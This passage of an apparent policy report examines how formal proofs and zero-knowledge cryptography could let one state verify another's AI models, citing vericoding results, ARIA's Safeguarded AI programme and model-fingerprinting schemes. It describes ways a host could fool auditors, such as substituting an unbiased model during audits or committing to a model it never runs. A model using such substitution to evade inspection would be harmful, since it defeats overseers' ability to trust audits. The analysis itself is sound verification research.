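AI could reduce this cost, even if nobody trusts it, because a proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Suppose an AI system must prove that the pump routine's final step, min(d, 10), never gives a dose above 10. It can cite the theorem in Lean's library that min(a, b) ≤ b for all whole numbers a and b, with a = d and b = 10. The checker substitutes these values, gets min(d, 10) ≤ 10, and accepts the proof because this matches the claim. If the AI instead cites the theorem that min(a, b) ≤ a, the checker gets min(d, 10) ≤ d and rejects the proof because this doesn't match. The checker handles a proof with millions of steps in the same way. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) states that the checker only has to implement the logical theory correctly.

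Mathematicians already rely on machine checking for proofs that nobody could read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker on the proof and said it had "full confidence" in the result.

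Software usually has no agreed statement of what should be proved, unlike the Riemann Hypothesis, which has a short statement that mathematicians agreed on long ago. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, writes that before AI can verify the world's software, as some companies want, someone has to specify what each application should do, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong in use.

### How often AI succeeds

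In vericoding, an AI system writes a program together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a given specification. Max Tegmark and his colleagues tested this in 2025 on 12,504 specifications in three languages, requiring the code and whatever proof the language's verifier needed. The table gives the success rates from *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025).

| Language | Specifications | Success rate | How the proof works |
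|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% | The AI adds hints, and an automatic solver looks for the remaining steps. |
| Rust, with a tool called Verus | 2,334 | 44% | The AI adds hints, and an automatic solver looks for the remaining steps. |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% | The AI has to produce a proof that Lean's small checker accepts. |

The tasks differ between languages, so the rates don't measure only how hard each language is. The AI systems did best in Dafny, but an inspecting state that accepted a Dafny result would have to trust Dafny's verifier and its solver, which are far larger than the 300-line checker that Tegmark describes.

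These rates are already out of date. Tegmark reported that on an easier task, proving that existing code meets its specification, AI had improved from 68 to 96 percent in a year. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, May 2026) reports a test of Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of short programming problems in Lean. Claude Code proved programs correct against a sound reference specification for 87.5 percent of the problems. The two Lean results don't measure progress on one test, because Tegmark's problems were different and Claude Code could read error messages and revise its work. But they do suggest that 27 percent understates what AI can do now.

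AI can still get stuck on proofs that people find manageable. *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes four attempts to prove a result about Rust's memory rules. Claude compiled its proof more than 3,000 times without finishing it. A student then completed the remaining cases in two days.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Unlike benchmark problems, most software in use is long and lacks a specification. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, reported an attempt to verify such software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes using Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually tests open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

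The project took its specifications from the tests in OSS-Fuzz, which runs small programs that pass random data to a library to find crashes. Claude turned each test into a mathematical claim that the library won't crash on any input that meets certain conditions, and then tried to prove it.

RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), a news report, describes how Claude proved such claims for 239 entry points, the functions through which data enters a library. The proofs were about compiled machine code, so a compiler bug couldn't undermine them. They came to about 180 million lines, and Rocq, an established proof checker, checked them against the specifications. A typical proof was about 600,000 lines, longer than the entire proof of seL4. Length is a poor measure of difficulty here, because machine code takes many small steps to do what C does in one, and no person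 had to write those steps out.

The work also exposed hundreds of bugs. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination ordinary tests would rarely include. Another could make a program write outside its permitted memory while decompressing a file. Others included a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logical error that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. Claude repaired bugs and then wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

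This largely answers the advice not to verify existing code, at least for a simple property like not crashing. But that is a weak requirement, which a decompression library could meet even if it always returned the wrong file. Anthropic also says that verified software isn't free of errors, and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. So far the work covers only programs that do one thing at a time (single-threaded), contain all the code they need, and run on RISC-V processors in a modelled version of Linux. Data centres mostly use other processors, and much of their software does many things at once.

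Anthropic was testing its own model, and Theorem's business is verification, so both had an interest in a good result. That matters less here than it would for a benchmark score, because anyone with the files can check the proofs by running Rocq. It matters more for things the proofs can't show, such as how often Claude failed or what the work cost. The figure of 123 isn't a success rate, since OSS-Fuzz contains more than a thousand projects.

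### Who writes the specification

Suppose two states agree that a data centre must keep a log of every large computing job, and the host state has an AI write the logging software. The AI supplies a valid proof that every entry in the log describes a job that ran. Software that never records anything also meets this specification, because an empty log contains no false entries. The inspectors also need proof that every large job has an entry. Even then, if the specification defines "job" as work that arrives through the usual queue, a technician could start a job from another terminal without leaving a record. The proof checker would accept the proof in all of these cases.

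An AI that writes the program, the proof and the specification could leave an inconvenient requirement out of the specification, by accident or because someone built it to. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but other evidence supports their claim. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct had Claude write both the theorem statements and the proofs for a cryptographic protocol, and most of the human work was checking that the statements meant what people intended.

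An experiment in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) shows how much it helps to know the right requirement. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule its program was supposed to follow. The model found 8 bugs when it wrote informal correctness proofs and 11 when it reviewed the code, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). When the researchers also told it the rules, it found all 21 with informal proofs and 20 with code review. Some Claude models could recall many of the older bugs from training, which may have raised the scores. But recall was possible with or without the rules, so it doesn't easily explain why the rules made such a difference.

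AI is also getting better at writing specifications. In the CLEVER experiment, Sosso and colleagues considered 98.8 percent of Claude's specifications "arguably valid". On the part of the benchmark with correct references, 81.3 percent passed the benchmark's own scoring, which requires a proof that a new specification is equivalent to the reference one. Some of the rejected specifications may have been right but hard to prove equivalent. Some of the benchmark's reference specifications also seem to have been wrong, since part of the benchmark had to be set aside.

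Rival states could each write a specification and then ask for a proof that the two are equivalent. This would catch a requirement that only one side omitted, but not one that both missed. Anthropic used a simpler version of this check when Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a separate tool confirmed Claude's statement of the theorem matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library.

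### Assumptions and checkers

The checkers also confirmed that the Fermat proof used only Lean's standard axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a programmer can add new ones. An adversary who added "this program never leaks data" as an axiom could prove it in one step. Software can list every axiom that a proof uses, so an inspecting state should ask for the list and reject any proof that relies on an unusual one.

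Assumptions aren't always this easy to spot. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. SP1's developers had proved statements about separate components, but they assumed that the mechanism connecting those components was correct, that memory behaved consistently, and that certain lookup tables were right. They disclosed these assumptions, but someone who heard only that SP1 was "formally verified" might not have guessed that they existed. Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use the phrase to mean many different things.

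The proof may also be about a translation of the program rather than the program itself. An AI system can translate existing code into Lean and prove things about the Lean version, but any difference between the two versions could hide a bug. The Anthropic and Theorem study avoided this problem by working on machine code, although it still relied on a description of the processor and of Linux.

Finally, the checker can be wrong. Mereja mentions a bug in Lean's checker in summer 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Such bugs are more dangerous when an adversary writes the proof. An honest mathematician is unlikely to stumble on one, but a state could use AI to search for one and keep it secret. The best defence is to check the same proof with several independent checkers and compare the results. Programmers have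 already written versions of Lean's checker in several programming languages.

### What an agreement could use

An inspecting state could use verified software to ease the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy. Suppose both sides install an inspection computer in a data centre and divide it into two partitions. The host's partition handles sensitive records, and the inspectors' partition receives only the totals that the agreement allows. A proof that the partitions are separate would assure the host that the inspectors' software can't read the model weights, and would assure the inspectors that the host's software can't alter their results.

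Access controls are also good candidates for proof. A proof could establish that no program sends weights out of a machine unless two officials from different organisations have approved the transfer. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security, and verifying properties like this came ninth in importance. A proof could also establish that monitoring software counts every computation sent to a chip, or that nobody can delete a log entry without leaving a trace. Like the helicopter's geofence, such controls don't require anyone to understand the program they restrict.

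The biggest difficulty is that a host state owns the building and can open the inspection computer, whereas the HACMS attackers couldn't touch the vehicles. The state may even have made the chips. Its engineers could replace the verified software or attach a device that reads the memory directly. A chip that checks its software before starting could make this harder, but that check can also have bugs. Claude found one in Caliptra, a component that performs the check. The bug could allow a chip to run unverified firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, and let an attacker bypass everything that depends on it.

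These proofs also don't establish how an AI model behaves. The proof of separation didn't cover what the quadcopter's camera program would do, and it remained valid while the red team destroyed that program. Similarly, a proof about a partition containing a language model could show that the model can't change its own access rights or send data to an unapproved address. But if the model is allowed to answer questions, the proof doesn't limit the content of its answers, and would still hold if the model gave instructions for making a nerve agent.

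## How funders and experts judge its maturity

An inspecting state can learn from experiments which proofs exist today. Before building an agreement around proofs, it would also want to know which ones are likely to exist in a few years, and for that it has to rely on the judgement of the people who fund and do the work. Their judgement is weaker evidence than a checked proof, because funders change their priorities for reasons unrelated to mathematics, and experts often rate how important research is rather than how close it is to being finished.

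### ARIA's original plan

ARIA, the British research agency, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple launched and directed the programme and is now its technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the beginning, has taken over as director. ARIA published the original plan, or thesis, in early 2024, and version 2.0 (Ammann, 2026) came out on 20 May 2026.

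Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme's 2024 thesis was to show that the most capable AI systems could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a political consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, which block any output without an acceptable guarantee.

The work had three strands. One group of researchers would build tools for writing world models, specifications and certificates. A second would train AI systems to use those tools. A third would apply the results to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or plans something physical, such as an electricity grid or a supply chain.

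According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's third strand was meant to demonstrate an alternative to the usual practice of selling access to AI through a general chat interface, where customers can ask a model for almost anything. Under the alternative, a grid operator might receive only a schedule for its power stations, with a certificate giving an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.

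This plan made most sense if the riskiest AI was not openly available, because a company that can use a model through a chat interface has little reason to accept a slower, more restricted version of it. ARIA says it started from the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both useful and harmful applications might not be made openly available, and that this has since proved false.

### Why ARIA changed course

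ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay a specialist team to develop. Applications for the strand's second phase were about to close, and he told colleagues he would probably choose no winner. They cancelled the strand after ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

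The £18 million set aside for that strand, about 30 percent of the programme's budget, went to the tools instead. ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical projects and shifted the applications strand towards cybersecurity. First-phase projects are continuing to their scheduled end, and ARIA is considering extending a few of them.

| | 2024 plan | May 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
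| Purpose | Show AI working under guarantees, and so build a consensus for gatekeepers | Use AI to make formal verification much faster and more widely applicable, and so make society more resilient |
| Tools | Mainly for guarantees about control systems | Also for software, chips, systems of many AI agents and scientific models |
| AI systems | Specialist teams adapt models to use the tools | General-purpose models use the tools |
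| First applications | Cyber-physical systems | Cybersecurity |

Ammann's second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers "has become less likely". This matters for arms control because the programme was partly meant to create the demand for guarantees that an agreement between states would need, and its director now expects that demand to come too late, if at all. Her judgement is about politics, though, and could have been the same even if the proof method were perfect.

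ARIA blames the pace of progress and doesn't say that any proof method failed. A funder might prefer that explanation to admitting that an idea wasn't working, but ARIA's decisions mostly support it. ARIA put more money into proof tools, which it would be unlikely to do if it had lost faith in proofs. Dalrymple also reached his view before applications had closed, so he wasn't reacting to a full set of disappointing proposals.

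The move to cybersecurity is stronger evidence about readiness. Dalrymple explained that the programme had to have an effect sooner because AI might change society sooner than he had expected, and that information technology gives quicker feedback. He seems to have judged that proofs about software would be useful before proofs about grids or supply chains. This makes sense because a proof about software often doesn't need a model of anything outside the computer.

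By cancelling those projects, ARIA also gave up much of the evidence that the original plan would have produced. Failure of the full programme would have given sceptics a good argument, while success would have given governments a working example of valuable AI behind a gatekeeper. With neither result available, ARIA's change of course shouldn't count heavily for or against guarantees about what AI does in the world.

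Ammann still wants to certify one part of the old design, control systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. She also hopes to return to cyber-physical applications as the tools improve. But she no longer suggests that the world is likely to require gatekeepers for powerful AI in time.

### What the programme has produced

ARIA's web page features one project, SAILS, which concerns supply chains for medicines. Its team, led by two executives of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for AI. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. This is useful preparation, since a guarantee about deliveries needs a model of how deliveries go wrong. But it is an early result for a programme past its halfway point, and the description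 doesn't include an AI system operating under a proved guarantee.

The cybersecurity work is newer still. ARIA invited proposals in two tracks until 1 July 2026. Teams in one track build security-critical components and prove properties of them, while teams in the other attack such components. Funding attacks is sensible because flaws in verified software tend to occur in the parts the proof doesn't cover.

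Keystone, a project from the 2026 call, is an attempt by Donaldson and collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to verify the software that serves language models. Donaldson had switched from proof to random testing, and his return to proof is a sign of how expert opinion is moving. The call was for production-grade components, a much higher standard than a laboratory demonstration, but Keystone has only just begun.

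Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent messages over dedicated wires but now often send them over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall could protect the connection between two sites without anyone having to verify the equipment at either end. He also hoped that AI companies would use ARIA's free tools to train their models, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests.

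Ammann describes a scale on which these results can be placed. It starts with toy examples and isolated mathematical results, moves to components, subsystems and properties of whole systems, and ends with software that people maintain and attackers have tried to break. The helicopter in DARPA's HACMS programme got a long way up this scale with a small amount of verified code. ARIA, whose chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to run HACMS, cites the programme as evidence that the approach can work. ARIA has not yet shown that its own tools can get as far with larger systems.

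Physical systems will be harder to prove safe. Ammann says an ordinary proof that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable may not be feasible. She proposes a neural certificate instead. In the drug example, a formula bounded the risk. Nobody could write such a formula by hand for a grid, so an AI system would train a second network to do the same job, and a small trusted checker would confirm that the second network had the right properties.

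Checking a certificate should take far less computation than finding it. However, the checker must confirm that the second network meets its conditions in every state the grid might be in, which is another neural network verification problem. Verifiers that easily handle a drone controller might also work on small certificates for larger systems, but a national grid has far more possible states than a drone, and its demand depends on what millions of people do.

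Ammann acknowledges that the programme hasn't worked out how to give people who didn't produce a proof good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question "and not some other system". For an inspecting state, this is the second claim, that the model in the proof is the one running. She thinks cryptography and secure hardware could help, but that researchers still have to adapt them to the size of the problem.

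### What research agendas say

In the 2025 Singapore Consensus, a panel of researchers described quantitative guarantees as an aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, has separate sections on defining a system's purpose, building the system and verifying it. It describes verification as assessing whether the system works as specified, which could include testing as well as proof. Both editions list research priorities, so including a topic means that the contributors want more work on it, not that a government could use it yet.

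*Science of Safe AI*, the report of the US National Science Foundation workshop, is more direct. It says that researchers from different communities are "just beginning" to address the problem, each from their own perspective, and names four groups that would have to combine their ideas. Specialists in how people use AI would work out which guarantees each use requires, and machine-learning theorists would design algorithms that make guarantees possible. Developers of large models would build safety into training, and formal methods researchers would create tools to check the result. Most of the successes so far come from formal methods researchers working on ordinary software, which needs less from the other three groups.

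That report dates from June 2025, before the largest demonstrations of AI-written proofs, so its judgement is probably out of date for software. It is less out of date for language models, because the later results were about programs with a clear specification and did little to help define what a model must not say.

*Expert Survey* (2025) gives a rough idea of how such work compares with other research areas. In it, 53 specialists scored areas out of five for importance and for tractability, meaning how likely further work is to make progress, and the two averages were multiplied to give a score out of 25. Forecasting what AI will be able to do scored highest, and six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities. Monitoring AI agents based on language models scored 19.7, with averages of 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. The respondents generally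 preferred practical evaluation and monitoring to theory.

These scores depend on very few people, because the survey covered 105 areas and each specialist rated only some of them. Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, and four rated tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Those tests scored 19.1, but would have scored 17 if one of the four had rated their importance three instead of five. The specialists were also judging what was worth funding, so a mature technique might score badly because it needs less research. The survey is reasonable evidence that specialists wanted better tests first, but it doesn't reliably show how well proofs work.

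Experts in AI security are more enthusiastic, partly because they want to prove different things. Gekker and colleagues argue that proofs can remove whole classes of vulnerability, whereas ordinary repairs fix one vulnerability at a time. This matters more as AI agents start to act in ways that people can't fully monitor. They say verification could secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components but can't eliminate every risk. In July 2026 they still wrote that AI coding agents "may" make verification affordable for components that were previously out of reach.

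In June 2026, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a page for public discussion of the study. The answer would help an inspecting state decide whether to trust the software around a model, but it wouldn't settle whether the model itself is safe.

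### What practitioners and investors think

Investors have started to back companies that write proofs. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that a start-up called &Truth has raised $70 million to automate formal verification, and that its competitor Harmonic has raised $295 million. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, works on C programs and chip designs, and companies including Nvidia are testing it. ARIA's budget is small by comparison. The funding suggests that investors expect a market for verified code and chips, but investors are often wrong about timing, and neither product guarantees that a chatbot is harmless.

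The fall in costs is more persuasive than the fundraising. A researcher who has since joined &Truth worked with colleagues to build an AI tool that verified the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day, for less than $500. A similar job had previously taken three specialists five months. If both jobs established the same properties, the tool did about 15 person-months of expert work for less than an expert would charge for a day or two, but that condition is worth checking before relying on the comparison.

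Practitioners are more cautious about formal verification. Will Wilson, who heads Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, says it spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws in the verified code through its own tests. He also points out that proofs don't protect against broken hardware or mistakes by users. Wilson has a commercial reason to favour tests, but independent testers have found the same pattern in other verified software. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers verification an important defence against cyberattacks but doesn't expect it to solve every problem.

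June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write the specification as well as the proof may get a false sense of security. Klein was the first author of the 2009 paper on the proof of seL4, and their company sells formal verification, so neither is hostile to the method.

Large technology companies already use proofs in a few places but have been slow to extend them. Apple verified its cryptographic library, for example, but its engineers have to be conservative about updates because each review takes so long. The same problem would affect an agreement between states. If a developer changes its software every week and a new proof takes a month, inspectors will usually have a proof for an old version. AI could solve this by writing proofs quickly, as long as people don't have to rewrite the specification each time.

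*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises a problem that lower costs wouldn't solve. Some researchers hope to keep AI safe by building tools that answer questions but never act. The speaker replies that somebody will turn such a tool into an agent with a few lines of code that ask it, in a loop, for the best next action as commands for a robot. A proof about the tool's answers could remain valid while the robot did something the proof didn't cover.

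The speaker still regards verification as an important part of a wider set of safety measures and objects mainly to exaggerated claims. A defender could propose extending the proof to cover the loop and the robot, which works for a hospital because it controls what it connects to its own systems. This helps an inspecting state much less, because the operator could add the loop to a certified model after the inspectors leave.

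### Forecasts that events have tested

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro, who are optimistic about provably safe AI, predicted that AI would take over writing programs and proving them correct. The vericoding results and Anthropic's proofs about existing libraries support that prediction. The claim that proofs will always be too expensive for ordinary software is now much less plausible than it was in 2023.

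The large demonstrations of 2026 started from programs that people had already written, so they don't test the other hope, which is to extract ordinary code from neural networks. Success at proving things about existing code is little evidence that anyone can turn a language model into code worth verifying.

Tegmark and Omohundro's broadest claim is that provably safe systems could counteract each of the catastrophic AI risks in an overview by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Those risks include bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI systems that seek power for themselves. This claim is harder to check because it has no deadline and describes what would happen if the necessary infrastructure existed, so slow early progress can't refute it. Verifying an image decoder also provides little evidence for it.

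In November 2025, Dalrymple predicted more specifically that general-purpose models would acquire the skills his programme needed without specialist training. Anthropic's project suggests that he was right about proof writing. But the original programme also needed models of the physical world and specifications of acceptable risk, and there is much less evidence that AI can produce those well enough that people should trust them.

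ARIA says its assumption that the riskiest AI might stay off the open market has held up less well. Progress in AI has helped people write proofs, but it has also made powerful models available with no one controlling access to them. An inspecting state should therefore be careful about assuming that rapid progress is good for provably safe AI as a whole.

Ammann says it is hard to forecast how far AI-assisted verification will extend, and asks whether it is safe to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. But she has committed the programme to producing credible demonstrations on important systems before it ends in December 2027. A good demonstration would be a verified firewall that protects a real power grid and survives a determined attack. The programme's list of possible applications does not include proving that a language model won't help anyone build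 a weapon.

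## Proving to another state which model ran

Even if a host state proves to an inspecting state that one of its models has some useful property, the host could still run a different model. Customers of AI companies face a milder version of this problem. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a company could quietly serve a smaller or more compressed model than it advertises, because customers see only the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes "fairwashing", in which a provider uses a biased model for its customers and substitutes an unbiased one during an audit.

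Inspectors could check which model ran if they had the weights, but the weights are what the host most wants to protect. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to identify a model without revealing it. The host publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, proves that the weights with that fingerprint have the property being verified, and links each answer or training run to the same fingerprint.

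### A fingerprint of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A host that publishes the string can't later pass off other weights as the originals. Cryptographers call the published string a commitment. A good commitment also hides the weights, and the host usually mixes in a secret random number so that nobody can confirm a guess at them.

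Sometimes the host needs to show that one piece of data is part of the data it committed to. Suppose it divides the weights into four blocks, A, B, C and D. It hashes each block, hashes the results in pairs (A with B, and C with D), and hashes those two results together to get the fingerprint. To show that block C belongs to the model, the host reveals C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The inspector can recompute the fingerprint from these and compare it with the published one. With a billion blocks, the host would need to supply only about 30 hashes alongside the block.

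Zero-knowledge proofs need a more elaborate fingerprint, which lets the host prove the result of a calculation on the weights without revealing any of them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *zkLLMPoT* that computing this fingerprint took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights on a single data-centre chip. At that rate, the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3 would take 14 to 16 hours. That seems practical, since the host computes the fingerprint only once for each version of a model. But even harmless further training changes the fingerprint, and the host then has to repeat the proof.

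A fingerprint also doesn't show that anyone uses the weights. Lim and Yong (2026) note in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". The host could publish the fingerprint of a harmless model that it never runs.

### Proving a property of hidden weights

The best tools for neural network verification need the actual weights. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that lets the host keep the weights secret. It builds on CROWN, the method behind the leading tool, α,β-CROWN. The host runs CROWN privately to find a straight line above and another below each unit's output. It then proves, in zero knowledge, that these lines are valid for the committed weights and imply the claimed property. Finding good lines can take a long search, but checking a pair requires only four inequalities, so the proof can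 leave out the search.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on networks with up to 2.9 million weights. The host needed five minutes to produce a proof, and an inspector could check it in ten seconds. An earlier system for proving fairness, a related property, could handle only about 100 weights. This is rapid progress, though VGG16, the largest image classifier in the 2026 verification competition, has nearly 50 times as many weights as PANDA's largest network. PANDA's main property is also a familiar narrow one, that small changes to a particular input don't change the label, and hiding the weights doesn't make proving it any more useful.

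Nobody has a comparable worst-case proof for a large language model, so Liang and colleagues propose proving a test result instead. The inspector first chooses a scoring formula, which might measure how strongly the model favours refusing dangerous requests, and the host commits to the weights. The inspector chooses the test questions only after that, so the host can't train the model to do well on them. The host then runs the test and proves that the committed weights produced the claimed score.

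Liang and colleagues estimate that generating a proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, so a complete audit of a working model might take longer.

In this scheme, the host sees the questions, so an inspector would need new ones for each version of the model. The inspector might also be reluctant to ask questions that draw on its own secret weapons research. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

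### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

The host must also show that the fingerprinted model produced a particular answer. Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and every entry in the result is a long sum. Many zero-knowledge systems use the sumcheck protocol, which lets an inspector check a long sum without adding it up.

Suppose the host claims that the values of f(a, b) = 2a + 3b + ab add up to 11 when a and b can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the claim is true. The inspector can check it as follows:

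1. The host adds up the values over b only and sends the formula g(a) = 5a + 3. The inspector checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The inspector picks a random number for a, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 23. The host now has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 23.
3. The host sends the formula h(b) = 7b + 8. The inspector checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
4. The inspector picks a random number for b, say 5, and calculates h(5) = 43. It then checks that f(4, 5) = 8 + 15 + 20 = 43.

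If the host had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a false formula for g. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false g almost certainly gives the wrong value at a number picked at random from an enormous range. The host would then have to defend that wrong value in the next round, and would almost certainly fail the last check. Checking a sum of four terms took two rounds, and checking a billion terms would take only 30.

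In a real proof, f depends on the secret weights, so the inspector can't do the last check alone. The host uses the commitment to prove f's value at that one point, which ties the answer to the fingerprint. Additional random numbers hide anything the formulas would otherwise reveal about the weights. The inspector also has to compare the fingerprint in the proof with the one the host announced, a step *NanoZK* (2026) includes in its protocol.

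Checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing it is slow. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips get much of their speed from using 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use numbers about 256 bits long. A proof must also account for every intermediate result of the calculation. In 2024, proving one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens took close to 15 minutes.

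More recent work indicates that much of the proving time comes from the weights rather than the text, so a host can save time by proving many requests together. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that increasing the input from 4 to 32 tokens raised the proving time by a factor of only about 1.8. Lim and Yong proved twelve short requests to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, in 182 seconds. They estimate that twelve separate proofs would have taken about 20 minutes. In both cases, the proofs covered only a sample of the calculation.

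Lim and Yong also completed a partial proof for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. They divided the calculation into 163 parts and had the host commit to the numbers passing between them. The host then proved the two parts that handle the prompt and the answer, plus three picked at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 were wrong, the chance of picking it would be 3/161, or about 1.9 percent. It would take about 160 independent audits to have a 95 percent chance of catching the same fault. The random choice must be made after the host has committed, and the host must not control it. This version isn't zero-knowledge either, so its proofs might leak information about the weights.

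Anchuri and colleagues' method checks even less of the computation. An inspector follows a random path back through the network from an output to the input and checks the arithmetic at each step. The host needs milliseconds to prepare the evidence. In tests, the method caught every substitution of a substantially different model, but it could miss a subtler change. It also reveals some of the model's internal numbers.

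Most proof systems also can't handle the arithmetic that AI models normally use, so the host has to convert the model into a version that uses whole numbers, and the proof is about that version. Lim and Yong found that the converted TinyLlama chose the same next token as the original about 85 percent of the time. An inspecting state should therefore insist that the host prove the property for the converted version and use that same version to answer requests. Otherwise the certificate could apply to a model that behaves differently from the one answering requests.

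The main advantage of zero-knowledge proofs is that the inspector doesn't have to trust the host or a chip manufacturer, though it does have to trust some cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proofs. Some systems also depend on public parameters that somebody must generate honestly. Lim and Yong used test parameters, which are fine for measuring performance, but rival states would want to take part in generating the real ones.

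### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

An agreement might limit how states train models as well as which models they use. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training substantially harder to prove than a single answer because it is long, often random and far more complex. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is designed to prove that a developer used only approved data, carried out every update in order and kept to the declared settings. The proof does not reveal the data.

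*zkDL* (2023) reported proving a training update in under a second, but for a network with only 10 million weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) extended proofs to language models with billions of weights by using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues report that proving one such step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds a step, a run of 1,000 steps that would normally take about four minutes would need almost three days of proving.

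Training a model from scratch changes every weight and takes far more steps. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the whole process with current techniques, so they test the finished model instead. Their test can't establish which data the developer used or how much computing went into the model, and a limit on training might depend on either.

| What the host proves | Model | Reported result | Source |
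|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 16 tokens | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| A whole generated answer | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Up to 86 tokens a minute | Xia and colleagues |
| A generated answer (vendor's claim) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | Xia and colleagues |
| One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
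| 5 of the 163 parts of one calculation | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 21 minutes, after more than 12 hours running the converted model | Lim and Yong |

These results come from different machines and security settings, so they aren't directly comparable. The claim about Gemma 4 stands out because, if true, proofs would be fast enough for ordinary use on a fairly large model. But it comes from a company blog post that hasn't been peer reviewed, so an inspecting state should wait for an independent test before relying on it.

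### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors could re-run some of the host's jobs and check whether the results match, instead of asking for a proof. The host would log every job, including its input, output and settings, and commit to the log. Inspectors would then re-run randomly chosen jobs on trusted machines. Those machines could hash the weights they load and compare the hash with the published fingerprint, which takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

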